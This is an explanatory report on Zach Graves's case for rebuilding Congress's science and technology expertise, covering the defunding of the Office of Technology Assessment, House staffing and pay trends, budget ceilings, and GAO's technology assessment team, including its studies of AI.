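# Zach Graves on Congress's science and technology expertise: staff, the GAO and the governing of AI

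## Zach Graves and the decline of expert staff in Congress

Zach Graves is a centre-right American technology policy advocate who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington. Since 2018 he has argued that the United States Congress has too little expertise in science and technology to legislate well on them or to oversee the agencies that spend money on them. The usual proposal is to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office inside Congress that lost its funding in 1995. Graves supports this, but he told Harsha in *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders*, an interview for Harvard's Ash Center, that such an office is "a necessary and not sufficient condition". He says Congress also needs more and better expert staff on its committees, in members' own offices and in its older research agencies.

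Graves is fairly relaxed about members embarrassing themselves at hearings, which is what the public notices most. One representative told a panel on quantum computing that he could follow about half of what the panelists said. Graves argues that nobody should expect a legislator to be an expert on quantum computing, digital advertising or most of what comes up for a vote. Members depend on staff for that expertise, so his case rests on how many staff there are, where they work and what they know.

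### From R Street to the Foundation for American Innovation

Graves's training is in the humanities. The Foundation for American Innovation's profile, *Zach Graves*, lists a degree in philosophy and a master's in aesthetics and politics, followed by a job managing new media at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He founded and directed the technology and innovation programme at the R Street Institute, a free-market group. In January 2018, he and his R Street colleague Kevin Kosar published a paper on reviving OTA. Later that year he took the idea to the House subcommittee that funds Congress.

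In *Zach Graves Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives*, Graves pointed out that Congress could restart the office simply by funding it, but he said "I am not calling for this to happen now" and asked only for a study. He named the National Academy of Public Administration as one body that could do it. The appropriations bill for fiscal 2019 ordered a study from that academy, as Graves and Schuman (2019) noted in *Fact Sheet*. Daniel Schuman, the co-author, was then policy director at the Demand Progress Education Fund, a left-leaning advocacy group.

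By that time Graves was head of policy at the Lincoln Network, which had started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs. A 2019 fellowship at the Ash Center led to the fullest statement of the case, Graves and Schuman's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020). He also hosted a public wiki for Future Congress, a coalition working on the same problem. The wiki included a record of past legislation on technology assessment. He became Lincoln's executive director in 2022. The group took its present name the following April, as Graves and Johnson (2023) announced in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, and he is now its president and chief executive. He also sits on the Polaris Council, which gives science and technology advice to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), one of the agencies whose limits he writes about.

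His position on OTA has hardened since 2018. On 19 November 2026 he signed the *Coalition Letter* (2026) that the R Street Institute published, which asks congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the office, possibly as early as December. The letter also asks for a substantial increase for committees, personal offices and support agencies.

### Who advises a member of Congress

A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four part-time or temporary ones. Members employed about 15 staff on average in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) study *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023). A little over eight of them worked in Washington. The Washington staff cover legislation on every subject and also handle the press, the member's diary and much of the mail. Committee staff, by contrast, specialize in one area of policy.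 They prepare hearings, draft bills and question federal agencies.

Both groups can call on the support agencies, the nonpartisan bodies that work for Congress. CRS is part of the Library of Congress and answers questions from members and staff, mostly with short briefs that summarise existing research. GAO audits federal programmes, and since January 2019 it has also had a team that assesses technologies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. GAO is by far the largest, with 3,250 employees and a budget of $589 million in fiscal 2019, compared with 543 employees and $125 million at CRS.

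Encryption, one of the problems Graves raised with the appropriators in 2018, illustrates the differences. A staff member who needed to understand the dispute within days could ask CRS for a summary of the arguments and the law. GAO could examine how well a federal agency runs its own encryption programme. Neither would provide a long, original study of how changing the rules would affect security, policing and business over ten years.

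OTA wrote studies of that kind from 1974 to 1995. Its technology assessments drew on several disciplines, went through expert review and set out policy options without recommending one. They took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. Graves and Schuman estimate that the office had around 140 full-time employees and a budget of $22 million a year at its peak; their earlier fact sheet lists 200 staff, including contractors. Only committee chairs, the director and a board with six members from each party could request studies. In November 1995 a new Republican majority defunded the office, mainly as a symbolic gesture to give itself moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere in government. Congress never repealed the law that established the office. A bipartisan bill would re-create it as the Congressional Office of Technology, as the Office of Rep. Don Beyer announced in *Reps.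 Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

### The cuts of the 1990s

OTA accounted for a small share of the jobs Congress cut. Republicans had campaigned in 1994 on the Contract with America, which promised to cut committee staff by a third, and they nearly did so in the House. Using CRS counts, Graves and Schuman found that House committee staff fell 32.9%, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996. Senate committee staff fell from 1,094 to 929. Over the same two years, GAO lost a fifth of its staff and CRS about an eighth.

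The table compares these figures with later ones. The recent congressional counts come from Petersen and from *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). Graves and Schuman used Brookings' *Vital Statistics* for the two agencies' figures up to 2015, and the 2019 figures are from their fact sheet.

| Staff | 1994 | 1996 | 2016 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,306 | 1,298 | 1,170 (2023) |
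| Senate committees | 1,094 | 929 | 1,153 | 1,194 (2022) |
| House Science Committee | 92 | – | 51 | 44 (2023) |
| House leadership offices | 112 | 128 | 239 | 188 (2023) |
| GAO | 4,572 | 3,677 | 2,989 (2015) | 3,250 (2019) |
| CRS | 835 | 729 | 609 (2015) | 543 (2019) |

Most of the committee cuts probably happened months before the appropriations bill to which Graves and Schuman attribute them. That bill, which also ended OTA, became law on 19 November 1995. The CRS staff counts come from telephone directories that the House and Senate generally published in the spring, and the 1995 directories already show 1,258 House committee staff and 915 in the Senate. The decline also began before the Republicans took control. House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and lost nearly 300 of them by 1994, under a Democratic majority.

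Staffing in the two chambers then diverged. House committees stayed near their new level for two decades, apart from a rise to 1,508 in 2010, and then fell to 1,170 in 2023, the lowest count in a series that starts in 1977. Since 2020 Petersen has counted people with two listings only once, which takes about 250 a year off the House total, so part of the gap with earlier years may come from the change in method. But the sharpest recent drop, from 1,320 in 2021 to 1,178 in 2022, came after that change. Senate committees had more staff in 2022 than in 1994, so the decline in committee staff over that period was in the House.

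The House Science Committee, the most important committee for technology, had 92 staff in 1994, 51 in 2016 and 44 in 2023. Because these numbers are small, a single year's count can mislead. The committee's count was 35 in 2018 and 54 in 2019. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology law, appears to go from 103 staff to 58 and back up to 93 between 2018 and 2020. Mass dismissals are a less likely explanation than a directory that went to press while a new majority was still hiring. Such timing can't account for a decline as large as the Science Committee's since 1994.

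While House committees lost staff, party leaders' offices grew from 112 staff in 1994 to 239 in 2016. Graves and Schuman read this as a transfer of power in which leaders filled the space that weaker committees left, and members came to rely more on think tanks and trade associations. The staffing figures fit that account but don't prove it. Leadership staff have also fallen since, to 188 in 2023 according to Petersen's table. (His text gives 177, but only the table's figure makes the House total add up.) The complaint about relying on think tanks is slightly awkward coming from a think tank's head of policy, though the paper acknowledges that some of them produce good research.

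None of these counts measures expertise. Graves and Schuman concede that they do not know how many of the people who left GAO and CRS were analysts rather than support staff. They infer from the size of the cuts and from anecdotes that analysis suffered. That seems a reasonable guess for GAO, whose staff was down by more than a third in 2015. The 2019 figure suggests that GAO had begun to recover, while CRS apparently had not.

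### From Washington to the districts

Members' personal offices look stable by comparison. The House total fell from 7,284 in 1994 to 6,532 in 1996, then rose to 6,893 in 1997, but these are estimates from a sample of 45 offices, so some of the movement is noise. Graves and Schuman argue that the staff's work changed even though the total was stable. The share of House personal staff working in Washington fell from 62% in 1985 to 49% in 2005. The rest worked in district offices, where staff mostly do constituent service, such as helping a voter with a late benefit payment or a visa. They report that the Washington share of Senate personal staff fell from 70% in 1995 to 61% in 2005.

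These percentages come from Schuman's own earlier articles. The CRS counts show the same shift, but at different dates. By Petersen's figures, the share of House staff working in Washington was about 64% in 1977, 58% in 1984 and 50% in 1994, then barely moved for ten years. So the shift was over before the cuts of 1995 and has a different cause, presumably that members of both parties found casework a good way to win votes. It has also partly reversed, with 3,707 of 6,680 House personal staff, or 55%, working in Washington in 2023. For the Senate, Petersen and Wolanin give 64% in 1995, well below Schuman's 70%, then a low of 57% in 2016 and 60% in 2022.

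Staff who stayed in Washington were not necessarily policy experts either. Graves and Schuman think these staff spent much of their time answering letters and dealing with the press. They report that Congress received about 106 million letters and emails in 2000 and 200 million in 2004. More recent testimony from Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, puts the yearly total at more than 81 million, including phone calls. The two counts almost certainly measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to infer a trend. There is no record of hours to show how much policy work the remaining staff do.

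### Base years and the newest figures

People who write about this decline measure it from different years, which affects how large it appears. The 2020 paper mostly starts in 1994. In the Ash Center interview, Graves said that support agencies had lost about 40% of their staff since 1989 and committees about 38%. Noveck, who is New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staff were roughly 40% below their 1980 level, and that CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office together had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s.

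Judging by the CRS counts, both committee figures describe only the House. House committees had 41% fewer staff in 2023 than in 1980, while Senate committees had only 9% fewer in 2022. Across both chambers, committee staff fell by about 28%, or 22% if measured from 1994. That is still a large loss for an institution whose workload has grown, but it is well below 40%.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 shows which way staffing is moving but doesn't include a full count. LegiStorm's *Congress By the Numbers* (2024) listed 11,309 House staff in December 2024, about 2,000 more than Petersen's total for 2023, but LegiStorm is a commercial tracker with its own counting method, so the difference is not evidence of growth. *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, by Nehls, is the better guide because it uses the House's own spending records. Staffing rose quickly after Congress raised members' office budgets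 in 2023. Budgets have been flat since, and staff numbers began to fall again in 2025. Nehls also found, in nearly a decade of data, that permanent entry-level jobs are slowly disappearing while offices take on many more interns and other temporary staff. An office can keep the same number of people this way but have fewer who stay long enough to learn a subject.

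## Staffing, pay and the House modernization committee

An expert report does little good in an office where nobody has the time or background to work through it. This is the main reason Graves and Schuman call a new technology assessment office "necessary but not sufficient". In the 2019 study that Congress ordered, the National Academy of Public Administration used the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability of members and staff to find, understand and use expert advice.

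### Why a new office would not be enough

Even if Congress got OTA back with all the knowledge, expert staff and working habits it had in 1995, Graves and Schuman argue, committees would have trouble using its work. The committees that ordered its reports now have fewer staff, and fewer senior ones, so each person covers more subjects and knows less about each. These staff will struggle to turn a long assessment into hearing questions or the text of a bill. Lobbyists, some of them former congressional staff, fill the gap by explaining the subject before a vote. Graves and Schuman think this does particular harm in technology policy, where an established company can use its political influence to hold back newer competitors. Even a committee that masters a report may not get to make the decision, because party leaders now settle many questions that committees used to settle.

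The evidence that reports go unused is mixed. Wendy Ginsberg, a House subcommittee staff director who had spent a decade at CRS, said at an October 2021 hearing that most congressional staff will not read a report of 30 pages or more. Graves also spoke at the hearing, and the transcript is in the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Modernizing the Congressional Support Agencies* (2022). The director of CRS testified that virtually every office and committee uses her agency in some way. So staff do take expert advice, perhaps mostly in short form, and neither witness showed that they take less of it than in 1995. Graves and Schuman mention that the British Parliament checks how often debates and committee reports cite its science studies, but they give no such count for Congress.

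In their 2020 paper, Graves and Schuman say that when money is short, technology assessment seems to offer the best return, ahead of more experts at CRS, on committees or in members' offices. This creates some tension within the paper, because if weak committees can't use reports, committees should presumably get money first. The best way to reconcile the two positions is to read Graves and Schuman as valuing the analysts as well as their reports. An analyst who has spent a year on quantum computing can brief a committee or answer a phone call, and so supplies some of the expertise that the committee lacks.

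They therefore want Congress to put its extra experts in senior posts and to spend a good deal more on itself. At the 2021 hearing the chairman, Derek Kilmer, asked whether committees should have their own nonpartisan staff, as in some state legislatures. Graves preferred more detailees, experts whom a support agency lends to a committee for a time, and said that an informal, trusted relationship with an expert is worth at least as much as a long report. The lending agency also keeps the expert when a committee changes hands and the committee's own staff leave. GAO already lends people regularly, but Ginsberg said that when she was an analyst at CRS she fought for such a posting and never got one.

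### The Select Committee and staff pay

The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress held the hearing. The House created the committee in January 2019 to study how the House itself worked. It had six members from each party, according to its *Final Report* (2020), and needed a two-thirds vote to recommend anything. The House first gave it a year, then extended it twice, to the end of 2022. On 25 July 2019 the committee unanimously recommended reviving and modernising OTA. The House included $6 million for this in its fiscal 2020 spending bill, but the Senate bill did not match it, and OTA still had no funding in November 2026.

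Graves was close to this effort through the Lincoln Network, which belonged to a coalition of outside groups that supplied the committee with research and witnesses and promoted its work. The committee held more hearings on staff capacity than on any other subject, and pay came up often.

Graves says little about pay in the 2020 paper or his 2021 testimony. The paper suggests in a footnote that GAO's technology assessment team might recruit better if it had its own pay scale. Schuman had written more about congressional salaries, and other witnesses made the fullest case on pay.

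One of them was Brad Fitch, head of the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. At a May 2021 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, published as *Congressional Staff Capacity* (2022), he compared three people who had worked on the annual defence policy bill. The executive branch official had 30 years' experience and earned nearly $200,000. The aide to a House Armed Services Committee member had four years' experience and earned a third as much. A defence contractor's lobbyist also had 30 years' experience and earned ten times the aide's salary. Fitch called the three representative, but he offered them as an illustration and had not drawn them from a survey.

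For years the House could not have matched the official's salary. The maximum for staff in members' offices stayed just below members' pay, which has been $174,000 since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Members dislike voting to raise their own pay, so the staff maximum stayed at $168,411 from 2009 to 2019. In August 2021 Speaker Nancy Pelosi carried out a Select Committee recommendation to separate staff pay from members' pay, and raised the staff maximum from $173,900 to $199,300. In May 2022 she raised it again, to $203,700, and announced a minimum salary of $45,000, which took effect that September. These figures come from the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022), which also shows that, in 2022 dollars, the new maximum was still lower than in any year from 2001 to 2015. The Speaker continues to set pay by order. The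 U.S. Code's *Title 2 The Congress* includes a pay order that Mike Johnson issued for senior House officers in January 2025.

The new minimum mainly helps the most junior staff, and the higher maximum helps chiefs of staff. Most policy work falls to people in between, whose pay depends on the member's office budget. Congress increased those budgets by 21% for 2022, but members could spend the money as they liked. Policy staff's pay seems to have risen since. The median legislative assistant earned $78,605 in 2024 and the median legislative director $120,715, both in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. After inflation, those salaries were 6% and 4% higher, respectively, than in 2023.

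A scientist can still earn much more in the executive branch. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for senior-level and senior scientific posts. The bottom of that range is about $31,000 above the median for a legislative director. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since those posts are for established specialists and most legislative directors are generalists, but Graves and Schuman want committees to be able to hire established specialists.

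### Turnover since 2021

The effect of these raises on turnover is hard to see. According to figures from the tracker LegiStorm in the Select Committee's 2022 report, 55% more House staff left their jobs in 2021 than in 2020, and turnover was the highest in at least 20 years. The underlying change was probably smaller, because people may have put off changing jobs in the first year of the pandemic. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 also left many staff frightened or exhausted.

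There is less evidence for recent years. Rackey (2026), in *Written Testimony of John D. Rackey, Ph.D*, told House appropriators in March that turnover in the legislative branch was near an all-time high, though he gave no number. Rackey used to work for the Select Committee and is now at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. If he is right, higher pay has not solved the problem. Staff told Fitch's foundation that money was their main reason for leaving, but the Select Committee also blamed long hours, poor management and the lack of a clear path to promotion.

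Turnover figures also mix moves within Congress with departures from it. House staff stay in one position for about two and a half years on average, but many then move to another congressional office. The typical staffer leaves Capitol Hill after four or five years. An aide who moves from a member's office to the Science Committee takes any expertise along, and Congress may even make better use of it there. Only departures from Congress matter for Graves's argument, and four or five years isn't long to master a technical field while also learning how Congress works.

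### The ceiling on Congress's own budget

Congress is short of money even though it decides its own budget. Each year a budget resolution sets a total for discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress votes on annually, which excludes mandatory spending such as Medicare and Social Security. The appropriations committees divide this total among 12 subcommittees, one of which funds Congress itself. Each subcommittee's share is called its 302(b) allocation, after a section of the 1974 budget law. In practice the committee chairs set the shares in consultation with party leaders.

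In fiscal 2019 that subcommittee received $4.8 billion out of $1.244 trillion, or about 0.4%. This had to fund members' offices, committees, GAO, CRS and the Capitol Police. A subcommittee that wants to spend $20 million on a revived OTA must cut something else or persuade the chairs to raise its ceiling. Graves and Schuman note that police costs in particular have been growing.

They describe the low ceiling as a choice, and the figures support this. For fiscal 2020, Congress agreed to raise non-defence discretionary spending by $24.5 billion. A 10% increase for the legislative branch would have taken $480 million, about 2% of the new money. The House committee voted for 3.6% and the Senate committee for 5.3%.

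Their figures for the longer trend are less reliable. They say that Congress's budget fell by $334 million after inflation over eight years, while its share of non-defence discretionary spending fell from 0.85% to 0.81%. Other spending rose by about 6%, so a cut that large should have reduced the share to roughly 0.75%. The two calculations probably use different base years or adjustments. By both measures, Congress's budget did not keep pace with spending on the programmes that Congress oversees.

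### Graves's case for funding GAO

Graves testified to the Select Committee on 21 October 2021. When Representative Dave Joyce asked the witnesses for their top two recommendations, Graves first proposed taking GAO out of the legislative branch's allocation and funding it as a share of federal discretionary spending, after an initial increase. GAO's budget would then grow along with much of the spending it audits. He admitted that the proposal was "a little bit of a difficult one".

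GAO took up about 12% of the legislative allocation in 2019, so the plan to move it out would also leave more money for committees and members' offices, unless appropriators lowered the ceiling to match. But under the formula, GAO would lose money whenever discretionary spending fell, and growth in Medicare and Social Security would not increase its budget, even though it would still have to audit them.

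He bases his argument for the increase on GAO's record. GAO estimates that for over a decade its work has saved more than $100 for each dollar of its budget, and that it has saved more than $1.1 trillion over 20 years. In *Lincoln Testifies on Modernizing Congressional Oversight and S&T Resources*, Graves (2021) said that extra funding could save "as much as $100" for each additional dollar.

The $100 is an average over everything GAO does, so it doesn't show what an extra dollar would return. That depends on the audits GAO isn't yet doing. If its managers already choose the most promising targets, the next audit will save less than the average one. A small budget can also raise the average by forcing the agency to drop its less productive work. But the next audit could save more than average, because federal spending has grown faster than GAO and some large programmes may have gone without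 proper scrutiny.

Savings also depend on agencies acting on GAO's advice. Graves reported that agencies had carried out only half of its recommendations after two years and 77% after four, and that more than 4,600 were still open in September 2021. Hiring more auditors would add to the open recommendations. Getting agencies to carry them out faster might save money sooner and at less cost than hiring, and Graves also asked for deadlines and public tracking to speed this up.

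Still, a return far below $100 per dollar would justify more funding for GAO. A 10 per cent increase in 2019 would have cost about $59 million and paid for itself if the extra money had earned a hundredth of the average return, which seems likely. But the savings appear elsewhere in the federal budget while the cost counts against the legislative branch's ceiling, so appropriators get no extra room to fund the agency. This budgeting problem is a better argument for Graves's formula than the $100 figure.

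### What the House carried out

The Select Committee made 202 recommendations and reported in December 2022 that 65% had been implemented. But by its own detailed count, only 43 of them, or 21%, had been fully implemented or resolved. The 65% also includes 89 on which the House had made partial progress.

The House did best on matters it could settle through its own administrators. It separated staff pay from members' pay, began regular surveys of pay and benefits, set up a central source of advice on hiring and management, and allowed offices to pay for job-related courses. It also created a digital service, but that team builds software for House offices and doesn't advise on technology policy. These changes may help to keep experienced people, but none of them adds scientists to committee staff.

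The committee's recommendations on expertise focused more on GAO over time. It later recommended that Congress write GAO's technology assessment team into law, and that GAO report each year on what its unimplemented recommendations could save and on bills that would address the most urgent ones. All three resemble requests in Graves's testimony, but others made them too, so his influence is unclear. His first request, the new funding formula, is not among the committee's recommendations. CRS told the 2021 hearing that it had created 12 extra posts in science and technology, a small step towards what Graves and Schuman wanted.

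Before it closed, the Select Committee asked the House to continue its modernization work within the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the chamber's operations. That committee and the House appropriators now follow the work, which has its own fund, the Modernization Initiatives Account. The fund has since shrunk, and in March 2026 Rackey asked the appropriators to restore it to its earlier level of $10 million.

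He also told them that committee budgets had stagnated well below their early-2000s level. He thinks this matters more since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can no longer count on agencies to fill the gaps, so it has to write more detailed laws, and Rackey says it lacks the expert staff to do so. He was asking for money, as Graves was in 2021, but the decline in House committee staff up to 2023 supports his argument.

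### Polarisation and party leaders

More staff would achieve little if the real obstacle is party conflict. Graves and Schuman cite a 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center that attributes Congress's weakness in science and technology both to too little money for expert staff and to the way Congress now works, with power concentrated in party leaders, decisions delegated to the executive branch and growing polarisation. On the second account, members ignore good analysis because their leaders have already decided how the party will vote.

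The history of OTA gives this view some support. The office had a good reputation and well-staffed committees to serve, and Congress closed it anyway. In 1995, a witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation testified that it did "good work and useful work" but called for its abolition. Philip Joyce, who has written a history of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Select Committee in 2021 that a quarter of the bills considered on the floor had no cost estimate from that office. If leaders will bring up a bill without a cost estimate, they will probably bring one up without a technology assessment.

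Graves's argument about staffing is harder to apply to the Senate, because its committee staffs have not shrunk as the House's have. If staffing were the main problem, the Senate should handle technology noticeably better than the House, and Graves and Schuman don't show that it does. Legislation is an imperfect basis for comparison because both chambers have to pass a bill, but their hearings and oversight could be compared, since each chamber controls its own.

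Graves and Schuman accept part of this, saying that a new OTA would be no panacea and that the structural and political problems "may be even more difficult to overcome" than the lack of money. They also argue that the two explanations are connected, because the cuts of 1995 shifted power from committees to party leaders, probably on purpose. Rebuilding committee staff would then return some of that power to the committees. The argument is plausible, but rebuilding would be slow and would depend on party leaders agreeing to pay for staff who would weaken them.

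The Select Committee managed to work across party lines even in the years of two impeachments and the attack on the Capitol. But most of its recommendations dealt with internal matters such as training, software and office space, which the parties have little reason to fight over. Similarly, extra expert staff would probably make the most difference on technical bills and routine oversight where party leaders have not yet taken a side.

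## The GAO's technology assessment team and how Graves would change it

Congress has never restored OTA, but it now funds much of the same work at GAO. The Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) grew out of a trial that began in fiscal year 2002. By 2024 it had 166 staff, more than the permanent staff OTA had at its peak. Graves wants Congress to fund the team well, but he doubts that an agency of auditors can run it properly without changes.

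### From a $500,000 trial to a full team

Congress set aside $500,000 for the trial, and GAO published its first assessment, on biometrics for border security, in November 2002. Graves and Schuman recount that outside reviewers thought GAO "did a very good job" but warned that technology assessment needs a different culture from auditing. *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives, Committee on Appropriations* (Graves 2019) puts the trial's later funding at $1 million, enough for two or three reports a year. In 2004 Representatives Rush Holt, a Democrat, and Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to turn the trial into a formal office with a board of members of Congress, like OTA's. Their bill failed, apparently because of its cost.

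Congress made GAO's technology assessment work permanent in the spending law for 2008 and let the agency spend up to $2.5 million of its budget on it. GAO then did little to develop the work for a decade. Senate appropriators pressed for something larger in 2018, and GAO launched STAA in January 2019.

The team began mostly as a reorganisation. Its 49 full-time equivalents (FTE) at launch came largely from two existing teams, according to GAO (2019), which planned to reach 70 by the end of that fiscal year and thought it might eventually need 100 to 140. Graves counted over 80 in March 2020 in *S&T Capacity at the Government Accountability Office* (2020), and by September 2021 he put the figure at over 100. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reported 166 staff in 2024 and projected 175 for 2025 if Congress provided the money.

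The team's present size is harder to establish. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Williams Brown (2026) asked for enough money to support 3,210 full-time-equivalent staff across GAO, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, but her budget table has no separate figure for STAA. A proportionate cut would leave the team with about 150 people. She named emerging science and technology as one of GAO's five priorities, so the team may have been cut by less.

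STAA assesses technologies and answers technical questions from Congress, audits federal science programmes, and writes guides to estimating the cost, schedule and technical readiness of large projects. It also runs an Innovation Lab that builds data tools for auditors. In January 2020 Graves and Schuman estimated that a little less than half of STAA's resources went to technology assessment, so its headcount makes it look closer to a replacement for OTA than it is.

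From 2019 to February 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments, 67 audits and 53 two-page explainers called Science & Tech Spotlights. Williams Brown listed 44 assessments in April 2026, including some still under way.

### How GAO assesses AI

An assessment usually starts with a request from Congress. GAO gives priority to studies required by law, then to requests from party leaders and from the chairs and senior minority members of committees. Requests from individual members come last, and GAO rarely takes them up. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can also start a study without a request. GAO says it often does this for technology assessments, although studies started this way took only 3% of the whole agency's audit and research resources in fiscal 2018.

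Staff then review the literature and interview federal agencies, companies and independent specialists. For many studies they also hold a one- or two-day meeting of experts, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, help find the participants. GAO worked closely with the National Academy of Medicine on three studies of AI in health care, which the two published jointly.

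STAA then sets out policy options. In a study of AI for forecasting storms, floods and wildfires, it found that machine learning was making forecasts faster and better, but that gaps in the data and a lack of trust were holding it back. One of its five options was to fill the data gaps that can make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. An assessment describes the likely benefits and drawbacks of each option and leaves the choice to policymakers, whereas an audit normally ends with recommendations to a particular agency.

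Before GAO publishes a study, other GAO staff check the draft's facts and its compliance with the agency's standards. The relevant federal agencies and outside experts from industry, universities and nonprofit groups also review it. The whole process can take a year or more, which is too slow for a committee that votes on an AI bill next month. GAO also offers Spotlights, which take about three months, and direct advice. In July 2024 its experts commented on a committee chair's draft AI bill in less than 24 hours.

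### The audit culture and the 2019 Academy report

In April 2019 Graves declined to choose between OTA and GAO. He told House appropriators that the obstacles to reviving OTA were mainly political, while GAO's were institutional. He thought GAO's programme had fallen short of OTA "based on nearly any metric" up to 2018, but he called the comparison unfair because GAO's spending on the programme was a fraction of OTA's budget.

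Graves worried mainly that auditors look backward. An audit examines what an agency has already done, usually against a known standard, whereas a technology assessment has to estimate what might happen and what people would think of it. Graves and Schuman later described GAO's approach as "just the facts", which suits auditing but is little help in assessing the ethics of gene editing or the effects of social media on democracy.

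Graves also thought GAO was slow and averse to risk. In 2019 he suggested that appropriators find out how many offices had to approve an STAA report before release. STAA was also politically weak. Committee leaders make most of the requests, so few members have a reason to think of STAA as theirs. OTA's equally narrow base of support had made it easy to abolish.

The National Academy of Public Administration shared some of these concerns in the study that Congress had ordered. In its October 2019 report, the Academy examined six kinds of science and technology support and found gaps in four: short and medium-length reports, consultation, contact with outside experts, and horizon scanning. The largest gap was in horizon scanning, which means studying emerging issues before they become active policy debates. The Academy considered only strengthening the existing agencies, or creating a new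 one, but chose to strengthen the existing agencies and add a small advisory office.

Under the Academy's plan, CRS would offer more quick advice, and GAO would develop STAA and change its procedures to suit technology assessment. A new Office of the Congressional S&T Advisor would watch for emerging issues and help committees recruit science advisers. Its head would also lead a council to keep the agencies from duplicating work. Graves and Schuman welcomed the finding of gaps, but they thought the Academy had analysed CRS poorly and had not said how to divide the money. The complaint about money is more serious, since each part of the plan would compete for the same small legislative budget.

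### A small service for private-sector technology

By January 2020 Graves preferred having both STAA and a new office. He and Schuman proposed that STAA keep most of OTA's old mission and that Congress add a smaller Technology Assessment Service. STAA would study federal research spending, purchases and programmes, where GAO already has expertise and authority. The Service would advise on emerging technologies in the private sector and how to regulate them. They thought this plan was riskier than building up STAA alone but could bring larger benefits.

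They would have built the Service on OTA's existing law, with some changes:

- The board of members would advise on studies but no longer approve them. It would include the leaders of the three committees most concerned with technology.
- The director could devote some reports to questions 10, 20 or more years away.
- A request signed by perhaps a tenth of a chamber could rank with one from a committee leader.
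- The Service would have to explore market-based solutions and "light-touch" policies, since OTA's own staff had found in 1993 that its options may have leaned towards federal intervention.

The last of these might win Republican votes, but a law that singles out one type of policy makes the office less neutral, and Democrats could reasonably object.

The division of labour between STAA and the proposed Service has also become less clear. STAA has since assessed how companies develop generative AI and what data they train it on, the sort of private-sector subjects that Graves and Schuman wanted the Service to handle. The case for a second office now depends more on GAO's speed and culture than on subjects GAO doesn't cover.

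Graves and Schuman argued that the Service would easily pay for itself, because it would need to add only about 0.0002% to U.S. GDP. They based this on OTA's peak budget, about $37 million in 2019 dollars, which is 0.00018% of that year's GDP of roughly $21 trillion. They compared the 0.0002% with the 0.02% of GDP lost to the government shutdown that ended in January 2019, about a hundred times as much.

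The arithmetic is right, but the Treasury receives only part of any gain in GDP. The federal government collected about a sixth of GDP in revenue in 2019. At that rate, GDP would have to rise by about $220 million, or 0.001%, for the Treasury to recover $37 million. A service smaller than OTA would cost less. Even the $220 million gain is far too small to detect in economic statistics, so nobody could check whether the Service had achieved it. The calculation shows that the Service would be cheap relative to what is at stake in technology policy, but not whether it would lead Congress to pass better laws.

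### Making STAA more like OTA

After that, Graves put more of his effort into STAA. In May 2020 he offered senators wording that would have the Comptroller General give STAA's director more independence and the power to hire and fire (Graves 2020, *Testimony of Zach Graves to the United States Senate, Committee on Appropriations*). By September 2021 he was arguing that Congress should make STAA "more OTA-like" unless it restored OTA.

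The table lists Graves's main proposals, most of them from the 2021 testimony, with the weakness each was meant to address. The last column relies on the GAO's March 2025 account and its April 2026 budget request.

| Proposal | Weakness | Position by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research independence like that of CRS | Backward-looking audit culture | STAA still one of GAO's 15 teams in 2025 |
| Its own hiring and purchasing powers | Slowness and risk aversion | None reported |
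| Separate budget line | Congress can't see what STAA costs | No line in the 2027 request |
| Advisory board of members | Few members feel STAA is theirs | None reported |
| Senate-confirmed chief science adviser | Weak links with members, little horizon scanning | None reported; GAO's own chief scientist does some of this work |
| Office in the Capitol | Few staff know STAA or can reach it easily | Weekly office hours in a House office building |
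| Outside experts on loan | Too little specialist talent and too few contacts | First group of postdoctoral fellows in fiscal 2024 |
| More self-initiated studies | Studies wait until a committee asks | Some assessments, and trend reports in 2024 and 2026 |
| Trial of citizen participation | Public values left out | None reported |

GAO has mostly made changes that let it keep control of the STAA team. Changes that would have altered the team's standing within the agency have not happened.

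In testimony on 2 April 2019, Graves asked for a council of outside experts and for policy options in STAA's reports, and both became standard practice. GAO's plan, dated eight days later, already included both, and Graves said he had not seen it. GAO had held more than 30 meetings and workshops by mid-March, and it said it added policy options because of what it heard there. Graves may have influenced the general discussion, but these changes didn't result from his testimony.

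The council became the Polaris Council, which first met in 2020, according to GAO (2022). It now has 23 members and meets three times a year. On its advice, GAO made the policy options more specific and began to identify who could carry them out. Graves had also wanted the council to make regular recommendations that Congress and the public could see, but GAO describes it as advising STAA.

Graves was already on the council in 2021, when he was urging Congress to expand the team he advised. He disclosed this in his written testimony when he asked GAO to start more studies of its own with the council's help. That would have given the council, and so Graves, more say over what STAA studied. His membership is a reason to discount his praise for STAA a little, though it hardly explains his criticism.

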